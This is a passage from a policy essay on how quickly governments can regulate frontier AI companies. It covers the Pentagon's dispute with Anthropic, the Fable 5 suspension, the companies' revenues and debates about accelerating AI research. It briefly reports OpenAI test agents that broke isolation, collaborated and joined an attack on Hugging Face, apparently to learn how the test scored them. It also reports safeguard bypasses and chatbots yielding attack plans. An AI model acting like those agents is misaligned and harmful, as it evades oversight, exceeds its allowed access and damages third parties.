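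Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. She found no motive to sabotage in Anthropic's conduct. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

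On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two to one. The 2018 statute behind it refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two main pieces of evidence the judges accepted. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

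The ruling has weaknesses. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its military model after delivery, so the majority relied on the company's control over training and updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also skipped the procedure the statute requires before excluding a supplier, which the majority called a harmless error. The majority thought the designation was a response to a refused contract term, whereas the California judge saw retaliation in the same record. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 statute also requires malicious intent.

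On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban stands for now, because the Pentagon needed to win only one of the two cases.

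Dalrymple compares the dispute with the Regulating Act of 1773 but notes that the purposes were opposite. Parliament wanted to restrain a company's violence, while the Trump administration punished a company for restraining the use of its own product. The administration still has a case. If the state should have the final say over the use of force, then a supplier that can veto military operations has taken some of that power, however good its reasons. People who agree with Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance might still prefer them in a statute, which a company could not relax to win a contract.

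The label has not given the Pentagon control over Anthropic. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, but it has not made the company supply a version without the restrictions.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days. Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned 9 June release, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

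On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

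The government ordered a narrower suspension than the company carried out. The government's letter barred access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown of both models to the order. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, an outcome officials had asked for a few hours earlier.

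It is less clear that the danger justified the order. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later ran its own tests and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She thought the response was out of proportion and said that defenders ask AI such questions all the time. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

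The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious breaches of its safeguards, and computing power for their own tests. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. From 26 June a set of American organisations could use it again with the government's approval, so officials now had a say in access to the model, which Anthropic had decided by itself on 9 June.

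The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Because this power already existed, the government could respond in less than a day, compared with China's ten days with Ant. It is doubtful that the statute covers the case, because a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer while the model itself stays on Anthropic's computers. A writer on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter nevertheless required a licence for the models rather than for particular answers. The controls lasted eighteen days, too short a time for a court to settle the question.

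Congress approved Roosevelt's legally doubtful 1933 bank closure within three days, but it did not have to vote on the Fable 5 order. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. No statute defines that level. Anthropic favours a legal power to block unsafe releases but objected that this order came without a transparent process.

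The test of effective control in the older cases was whether the company carried out an order it disliked. By that test, the state had effective control of Anthropic's most important product on the night of 12 June. That control covered two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks.

### Shares in the companies

On 5 June, a week before the Fable 5 order, Trump confirmed reports that the government might take stakes in AI developers, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of each large developer, and Trump said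 the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics.

Ownership is one way to reclaim power, but the reported plan was mainly about sharing profits. Parliament's 1767 bargain with the East India Company was also mainly about sharing profits, and it gave ministers a reason to protect the company's income. A government that pays households a dividend from OpenAI's profits would likewise be more reluctant to order OpenAI to stop selling a product.

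### The Hugging Face breach

The best candidate for a trigger came between 11 and 13 July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. OpenAI was using the agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well its models could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

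Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that month in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

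Congress showed some urgency about AI in mid-September. A National Public Radio report carried by NEPM attributed this to a series of grim warnings from the heads of the AI companies and did not mention the breach. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported on 14 September that the House was due to leave at the end of that week and return in early November. Some Democrats asked Johnson to keep the House in session until it had passed AI safeguards, but it left anyway. Several bills were pending, including a bipartisan proposal from earlier in the year that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in. Many Democrats also expected to win control of at least one chamber and were willing to wait.

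On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that commits the companies to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a law and no one can enforce it in court.

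Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new members take their seats in January. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and the bipartisan proposal's Democratic author was rewriting it, perhaps without her Republican partner. In the Senate on 2 December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can legally do that. Sanders's own bill had not moved since September.

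By that day, 139 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Congress had passed no law on how companies train or release frontier models. The Radio Act took less time after the *Titanic* sank, as did the Interstate Commerce Act after the Wabash ruling. The 1938 drug law came 257 days after the first elixir deaths, and Congress would have to pass a statute by the end of March 2027 to match that pace.

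The breach lacks many features of a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It was sudden and unusual, but it killed nobody, its victim was another technology company, and the public learned about it in stages over six weeks. The people best placed to explain it worked for the company that had caused it or for the small group of organisations that evaluate such companies. It may have mattered more inside the industry, by making the executives' September warnings more credible. If a statute follows, historians could reasonably treat the breach, the warnings or the election as its trigger, and each choice would give a different response time.

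Congress took until the autumn of 1914 to pass the antitrust laws that followed the election of 1912, and a similar interval from November 2026 would end in the autumn of 2028. In 2027 the Democrats will also face a president from the other party who has preferred agreements with the companies to laws. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate.

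### Revenue and penalties

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, up 47 per cent on the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). These figures imply that quarterly revenue more than tripled in six months, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, while Axios had put it near $70 billion a few weeks earlier.

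Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion from the public, a record for a first sale of shares, and another $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it.

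The penalties in the new laws look small next to these sums. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would already exceed $1 billion for the year.

Revenue, however, is a poor measure of power, and share price is a worse one. The Nasdaq fell by more than 11 per cent between early October and the flotation because investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. In nine months, Anthropic spent about $14 billion of its $33 billion revenue on infrastructure and computing. Britain first secured meaningful terms from the East India Company when the company ran short of cash in 1772, so a crash could strengthen the government's position too.

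A crash would also hurt more people than a year ago. Index funds may buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic sold, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering covered only about 7 per cent of the company, so these funds would own up to roughly 2 per cent of it. Ordinary pension savers have therefore begun to own the companies their governments want to regulate, though these holdings matter far less to public finance than East India Company stock did in Georgian Britain.

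### Which governments moved fastest

ChatGPT's release is a convenient common date for comparing governments, although it was not a trigger and the EU had started work before it.

| Government | Measure | Adopted | Months after ChatGPT | In force or enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Biden's reporting order | October 2023 | 11 | Until January 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act | June 2024 | 18 | August 2026, for general-purpose models |
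| California | Law on frontier developers | September 2025 | 34 | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 | January 2027 |
| Commerce Department | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 42 | Same day, for 18 days |
| Congress | None | None | 48 so far | None |

The executive branch acted fastest, but its measures were the shortest-lived. A president could issue the 2023 order without Congress, and his successor could cancel it the same way. The order on Fable 5 took effect within hours and ended after a negotiation. The supply chain label has lasted longer, but it depends on a court that may still rehear the case.

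How quickly the executive acts also depends on whom the president wants to help. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a personal scandal that raised questions about the company's sales to China. Lau and colleagues write that he returned eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly. The same month the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist and closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The department had earlier approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. A government this closely involved with an industry can move quickly to help a firm as well as to restrict one.

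The state laws take longer to enact but are harder to remove, and they share a weakness with early railroad and drug regulation. California and New York let a company release a model without permission. If it breaks the rules, the state has to discover the violation and sue, the same arrangement that kept the Interstate Commerce Commission weak for nineteen years. The European Commission is closer to the railroad regulator after 1906, because it can issue an order or a fine itself and leave the company to challenge it. Of the measures in the table, only the order on Fable 5 required a company to get permission first, as the 1938 drug law did.

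New York's law comes into force two days before the new Congress meets.

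## Whether slow reclamation is possible if decades of change take a few years

A new Congress meets every two years, however fast technology changes. This hardly mattered in the older cases, because the products changed slowly. Standard Oil, for example, was still selling kerosene when the Supreme Court broke it up. Some researchers expect AI to change so fast that a law could be out of date before the first lawsuit under it ended. If they are right, the lags of twenty to fifty years in the British and American cases are far too long, and even the quick responses may be too slow.

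### A century of technology in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They begin with research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into new technology. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, doubling roughly every eighteen years. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much, and estimate that it grows 25-fold every year.

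The 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Each year, AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running their models, and a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper to run. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. If a company has 2.5 times the computing power and each copy needs a tenth as much of it, the company can run 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the real growth would be faster, since a company could also run smarter models instead of more copies.

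They also describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. That number comes from dividing 2,400 per cent by about 4 per cent, which exaggerates the difference. On these assumptions, AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks. Measured by doubling time, it grows around 80 times faster than human effort, and the argument works just as well with that smaller number.

The important moment is when AI research effort catches up with human research effort. If human effort is 1, then a year before the two are equal AI adds 0.04, which hardly anybody would notice. The total is 2 when they are equal and about 26 a year later. Research effort would have grown slowly for decades and then thirteenfold in a year.

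This depends on AI systems being able to do all the work of researchers, and on the trends continuing after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the trends to slow. They think training runs can grow about 10,000-fold more before hitting limits such as electricity supply, and that better methods could add another 1,000-fold. Over a decade, that is about a fivefold gain each year in the effective computing power behind the best models, compared with more than tenfold until now.

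It is harder to know how much technology the extra effort would produce. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent on something AI can't speed up, such as a clinical trial, the project can run at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology moving much faster than drug development or high-energy physics. A century of progress in a decade is therefore most plausible in software, which is also where the AI companies have most of their power.

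### Why a uniform speed-up would change nothing

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote after the real crisis that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

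The danger is asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human decisions and institutional timetables don't. If everything sped up tenfold, Kennedy and his advisers would think and talk ten times as fast, presidential elections would come about every five months, and the same events would happen in the same order, so the speedup wouldn't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the same hundred years of technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

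The table applies this to the older cases. The third column shows how many years of normal-pace change would happen during the delay if technology moved ten times as fast. The last column shows how quickly a state would have to act to see no more change than the state in the original case did.

| Delay | Time it took | Change during it at ten times the pace | Time allowed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
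| Standard Oil, from gaining power to the break-up | 31 years | 310 years | 3 years |
| East India Company, from the diwani to Pitt's Act | 19 years | 190 years | 23 months |
| The lawsuit against Standard Oil, to the final ruling | 4½ years | 45 years | 5 months |
| Indian rebellion to Crown rule, 1857–58 | 15 months | 12½ years | 6 weeks |
| First elixir deaths to the drug law, 1937–38 | 257 days | 7 years | 26 days |
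| Wabash ruling to the Interstate Commerce Act | 102 days | 3 years | 10 days |

At that pace, Parliament in 1858 would have had to debate bills from two governments, reject one, change prime minister and pass an Act in about six weeks. The American government has since acted faster, when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a day, but it used an existing power rather than passing a law.

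A state needs to keep up with the company, not with technology in general, as the arithmetic assumes. The East India Company was harder to control in 1803 than in 1765 because it had far more soldiers; better muskets mattered little. If AI developers' power over everyone else grows more slowly than their models improve, the table overstates the problem.

### Which delays would shrink

Faster change would probably shorten one part of the old lags, the wait for a trigger, because more powerful systems in more hands should produce accidents and scandals sooner. In the cases with a trigger, the wait for it ranged from less than half of the lag to most of it. The next table splits each lag at the trigger, then recalculates the total as if the trigger had come ten times sooner and nothing else had changed.

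| Case | Years before the trigger | Years after it | Total if triggers came ten times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 7 | 12–16 | 13–17 |
| American railroads | 16 | 20–25 | 22–27 |
| Standard Oil | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| American bankers | 12 | 28 | 29 |
| Russian oligarchs | 5 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Ant Group and Alibaba | 7 | 1 | About 2 |

Standard Oil's lag falls from 31 years to 12, the largest reduction in Britain or America. But if change came ten times faster, those 12 years would still bring 120 years' worth of it. The bankers' lag falls from 40 years to 29 and is then the longest in the table, because the government spent most of that time working out who should be in charge of the Federal Reserve. Only China ends up with a lag of about two years, because it did not have to persuade a legislature or a court.

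Faster change may not even shorten the wait for a trigger. Two of the older triggers were changes of president, and technology doesn't bring elections forward. Several alarming events at once can also be less likely to produce a law than a single one. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists examples from a few weeks of November 2026. Outages hit banks and the National Security Agency. Congress's own investigators, posing as attackers, tested four leading chatbots and got usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the electricity grid, each in under twelve hours. The Nvidia scandal broke at about the same time. Any of these might have led to a law in a quiet year, but politicians with limited attention had to choose between them, and that Congress was about to end.

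After a trigger, AI can speed up the reading and writing. Government lawyers took evidence against Standard Oil for more than a year and a half, and software could sort 12,000 pages in an afternoon. But AI can't make an opposing party agree, shorten the time a defendant gets to prepare, or get a judge to decide before she has thought about the case. The House of Representatives was due to be away for about seven weeks before the November election. If change came ten times as fast, about sixteen months' worth would have happened during that recess.

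### Is AI research speeding up?

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, there was little direct evidence. Some has since come from inside two companies. METR spent eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

The main evidence is METR's plot of how Anthropic's models scored on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to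 AI helping with the research. Its best guess for AI's share is about 80 per cent, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Allowing for all its uncertainties, METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster". He may well be right, but the best outside check on how fast Anthropic is moving was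 one that Anthropic invited and could edit. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies do give it access to their models.

The comparison also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up is obvious and very dangerous, but he concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. A regulator who saw only the public models could therefore have reasonably concluded that there was no sustained speed-up.

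Staff estimates are much higher. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as without AI. If they were right about their whole jobs, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. But these were informal polls, and people are bad at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. Employees may also write code twelve times faster but still wait just as long for experiments to finish, which is the same problem as with clinical trials. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

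Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI help doubles the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company said its models had not reached it. METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the document accompanying its newest released model, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model by itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the company set the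 threshold, judged whether it had met it and chose when to announce that it had, and no official was involved.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those to write software for running finished models.

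Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing to delegate different tasks. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the report, some researchers working on the early stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

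On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives both rates. The equivalent figure at Anthropic is 90 per cent, but the periods and models differ, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's earlier report, published in September under the same main title as the study, warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the measures of activity inside the company.

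The best evidence is of a rough doubling at one company, on well-specified tasks, and much less at another. Neither result is close to a tenfold acceleration of technology as a whole. At twice the normal pace, a 19-year delay would contain 38 years of change, and a government that wanted to match the response of 1857–58 would have seven or eight months. That deadline would be hard but possible to meet, and the drug law of 1938 came close to it. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data can show that progress has sped up, but it is weak evidence that progress will keep speeding up.

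### The case that the window closes

People who think the state has to act soon usually believe that the companies' advantage will compound. A developer whose models do most of its research gets better models sooner, and those models do the next round of research. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a company three months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by two and a half years of ordinary progress. Its lead over a government's experts would grow in the same way, since they would be studying last quarter's model while the company used the next one.

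An opinion piece carried by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado describes the delay as the industry's plan. It says the companies sue the states, intimidate legislators and slip clauses overriding state laws into bills that Congress has to pass, until their products are too embedded for anyone to restrain. The piece cites the Gilded Age as grounds for hope, saying it ended because the states refused to wait for Washington. That is half right. The Supreme Court upheld the states' railroad laws in 1877, but nine years later it barred them from regulating interstate journeys, and Standard Oil escaped Ohio's authority by moving to New Jersey. The states mostly kept the issue alive until Congress and a president were ready to act.

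The window could also close if states come to depend on the AI companies. Public finances are still far less tied to these companies than Britain's were to the East India Company, but that could change, and the armed forces might one day be unable to plan without the companies' models.

The deepest worry is that ordinary people may have less to bargain with. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, made part of this argument on 3 November in Mounk's interview *Martin Wolf on Democratic Capitalism After Trump*. He thinks industrial capitalism supported democracy by producing educated workers who could easily organise. In his view, that support has been weakening for some time, and social media and now AI are making it even harder for people to organise. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that states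 serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and a few companies paid the taxes, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

The older cases support this less than one might expect, because workers' power did little to reclaim anything from a company. Federal troops sided with the companies in the railroad strike of 1877, and in 1920 Congress rejected the unions' plan for public ownership of the railroads. Farmers, merchants and rival businessmen did more, through votes and lawsuits. Since strikes were rarely used to reclaim power, losing them would do far less harm than losing meaningful elections.

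Voters still have plenty of leverage. More than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres passed in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But AI had not yet replaced most of these voters at work, so the result is weak evidence of how much leverage they would have after it did.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's narrower claim holds up better. They accept that advanced AI, if it does what people want, could help with many of the problems it creates, so some of the work can wait. But a few solutions are possible only beforehand, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions. This is presumably because a company or country has some reason to promise to share while it doesn't know whether it will come out ahead, but none once it has won. The evidence on research speed doesn't count against this, because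 the promise would be easier to get now than later even if the pace only doubled.

### The case that there is still time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three steps that each move at their own pace: progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes can do serious harm will be slow to adopt AI, for good reasons.

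If they are right, a state has most of the time it had with the railroads. A company gains power over a farmer or a hospital only when that farmer or hospital can no longer manage without it, and that takes years however good the models get. Reclamation would then depend much less on better models in the laboratory than on when hospitals and local governments had rebuilt their work around them.

This reasoning doesn't cover power that doesn't depend on customers adopting AI. An agent can break into a company's computers whether or not the company has adopted AI, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's without being invited. AI can also help someone design a weapon without being widely adopted. The slow-adoption view is therefore most reassuring about prices, jobs and dependence, and least reassuring about security, where the American government has already intervened.

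If slow adoption limits AI's effects, it limits them least in the AI companies themselves, the one industry whose output is better AI. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which was 62 per cent more than in September. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, up from half a shift in May. This increase did not require anyone to rearrange a factory.

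Some people are hopeful because governments have some power over AI companies' physical operations. The companies' offices and staff are within reach of the courts, their chips come from a supply chain that Washington can partly close, and their electricity comes from grids that governments regulate. A state or county can refuse a data centre a permit within days, without understanding the models inside it, while building one elsewhere takes much longer.

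Control over hardware has limits, though. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without its training compute growing any faster, so limiting the company's supply of chips would slow it less precisely than if progress depended only on hardware. Restrictions on chips and power also do nothing about a stolen model, since a finished model is only a file. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies.

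AI might also speed up the state. In ChinaTalk's interview *The Agentic State*, Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, argues that agents are good at the routine reading, checking and form-filling that make up much of officials' work, so a building permit could take minutes instead of months. An agency with such tools could read everything a company filed, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission never managed to read all the tariffs filed with it.

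The companies and their lawyers would have the same tools. Ilves expects AI to bury governments in paperwork unless they redesign their services. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had filed one freedom of information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. A regulator that needed Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to keep up with the same company's filings would also depend on that company in a new way. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI advisers could help a great deal, still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions.

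The last hope is that legislatures can move fast when they want to. Congress passed four emergency laws within a year each, the quickest in 69 days. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the new Congress could start at once, despite the threat of a veto, by passing measures that are popular in both parties. He thinks some might get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. The measures include requiring the companies to protect their models from theft, and perhaps whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. He adds that Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills. He cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

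He is more cautious about a strong standalone law. He thinks it could get the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster, but that Congress could hardly override a veto without watering the law down.

Congress's record on AI in 2026 is a reason for caution. In June Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, supported a federal AI bill because it would begin to build the machinery for governing AI, but he thought "Washington's dysfunction" would probably kill it. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he worried that waiting for a Democratic Congress to write something better would waste a great deal of time. Asked that month whether Congress could pass anything that year, Senator Maria Cantwell replied, "It's June," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September Speaker Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according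 to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill did not pass that year, as Hashim had expected.

The election changed the balance of seats in Congress, but Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own committees' territory. The states may well act faster. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, which gives supporters of state AI laws more places to try to pass them.

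### Government control as the danger

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the idea that faster public control is good. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission first, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. He has since applied this argument to AI, and argues that an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would itself be a serious threat to liberty.

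A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require AI developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before releasing them, and would let the department take over the technology if it thought certain disasters likely enough. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fewer people will work on the best models if the government can seize any company whose product is too good. Investors in Yukos faced a similar risk of seizure.

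Thierer's side got some of its best evidence in 2026 from the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, which one federal judge found to be retaliation, and from the sudden order to suspend Fable 5. According to Kornbluh, who wants more control over AI, President Trump's latest threat of agency action was to have the securities regulator require that the technology be called "Super Intelligence".

People with very different politics share part of the objection. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency with strong powers, but it also objects to the June deals. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. If it is quick because it skips hearings, published reasons and courts, then those same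 omissions make it dangerous.

Thierer's remedy works best for harms that show up early and can be undone. The patent medicines of the 1930s visibly killed people, and it still took a mass poisoning to stop companies from selling untested drugs. If the harm were a stolen model or a company that nobody could overrule, a lawsuit afterwards would do little good. Thierer also has to explain why this power is safer in private hands than in public ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the dangers a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI, and that could be a president as easily as a chief executive.

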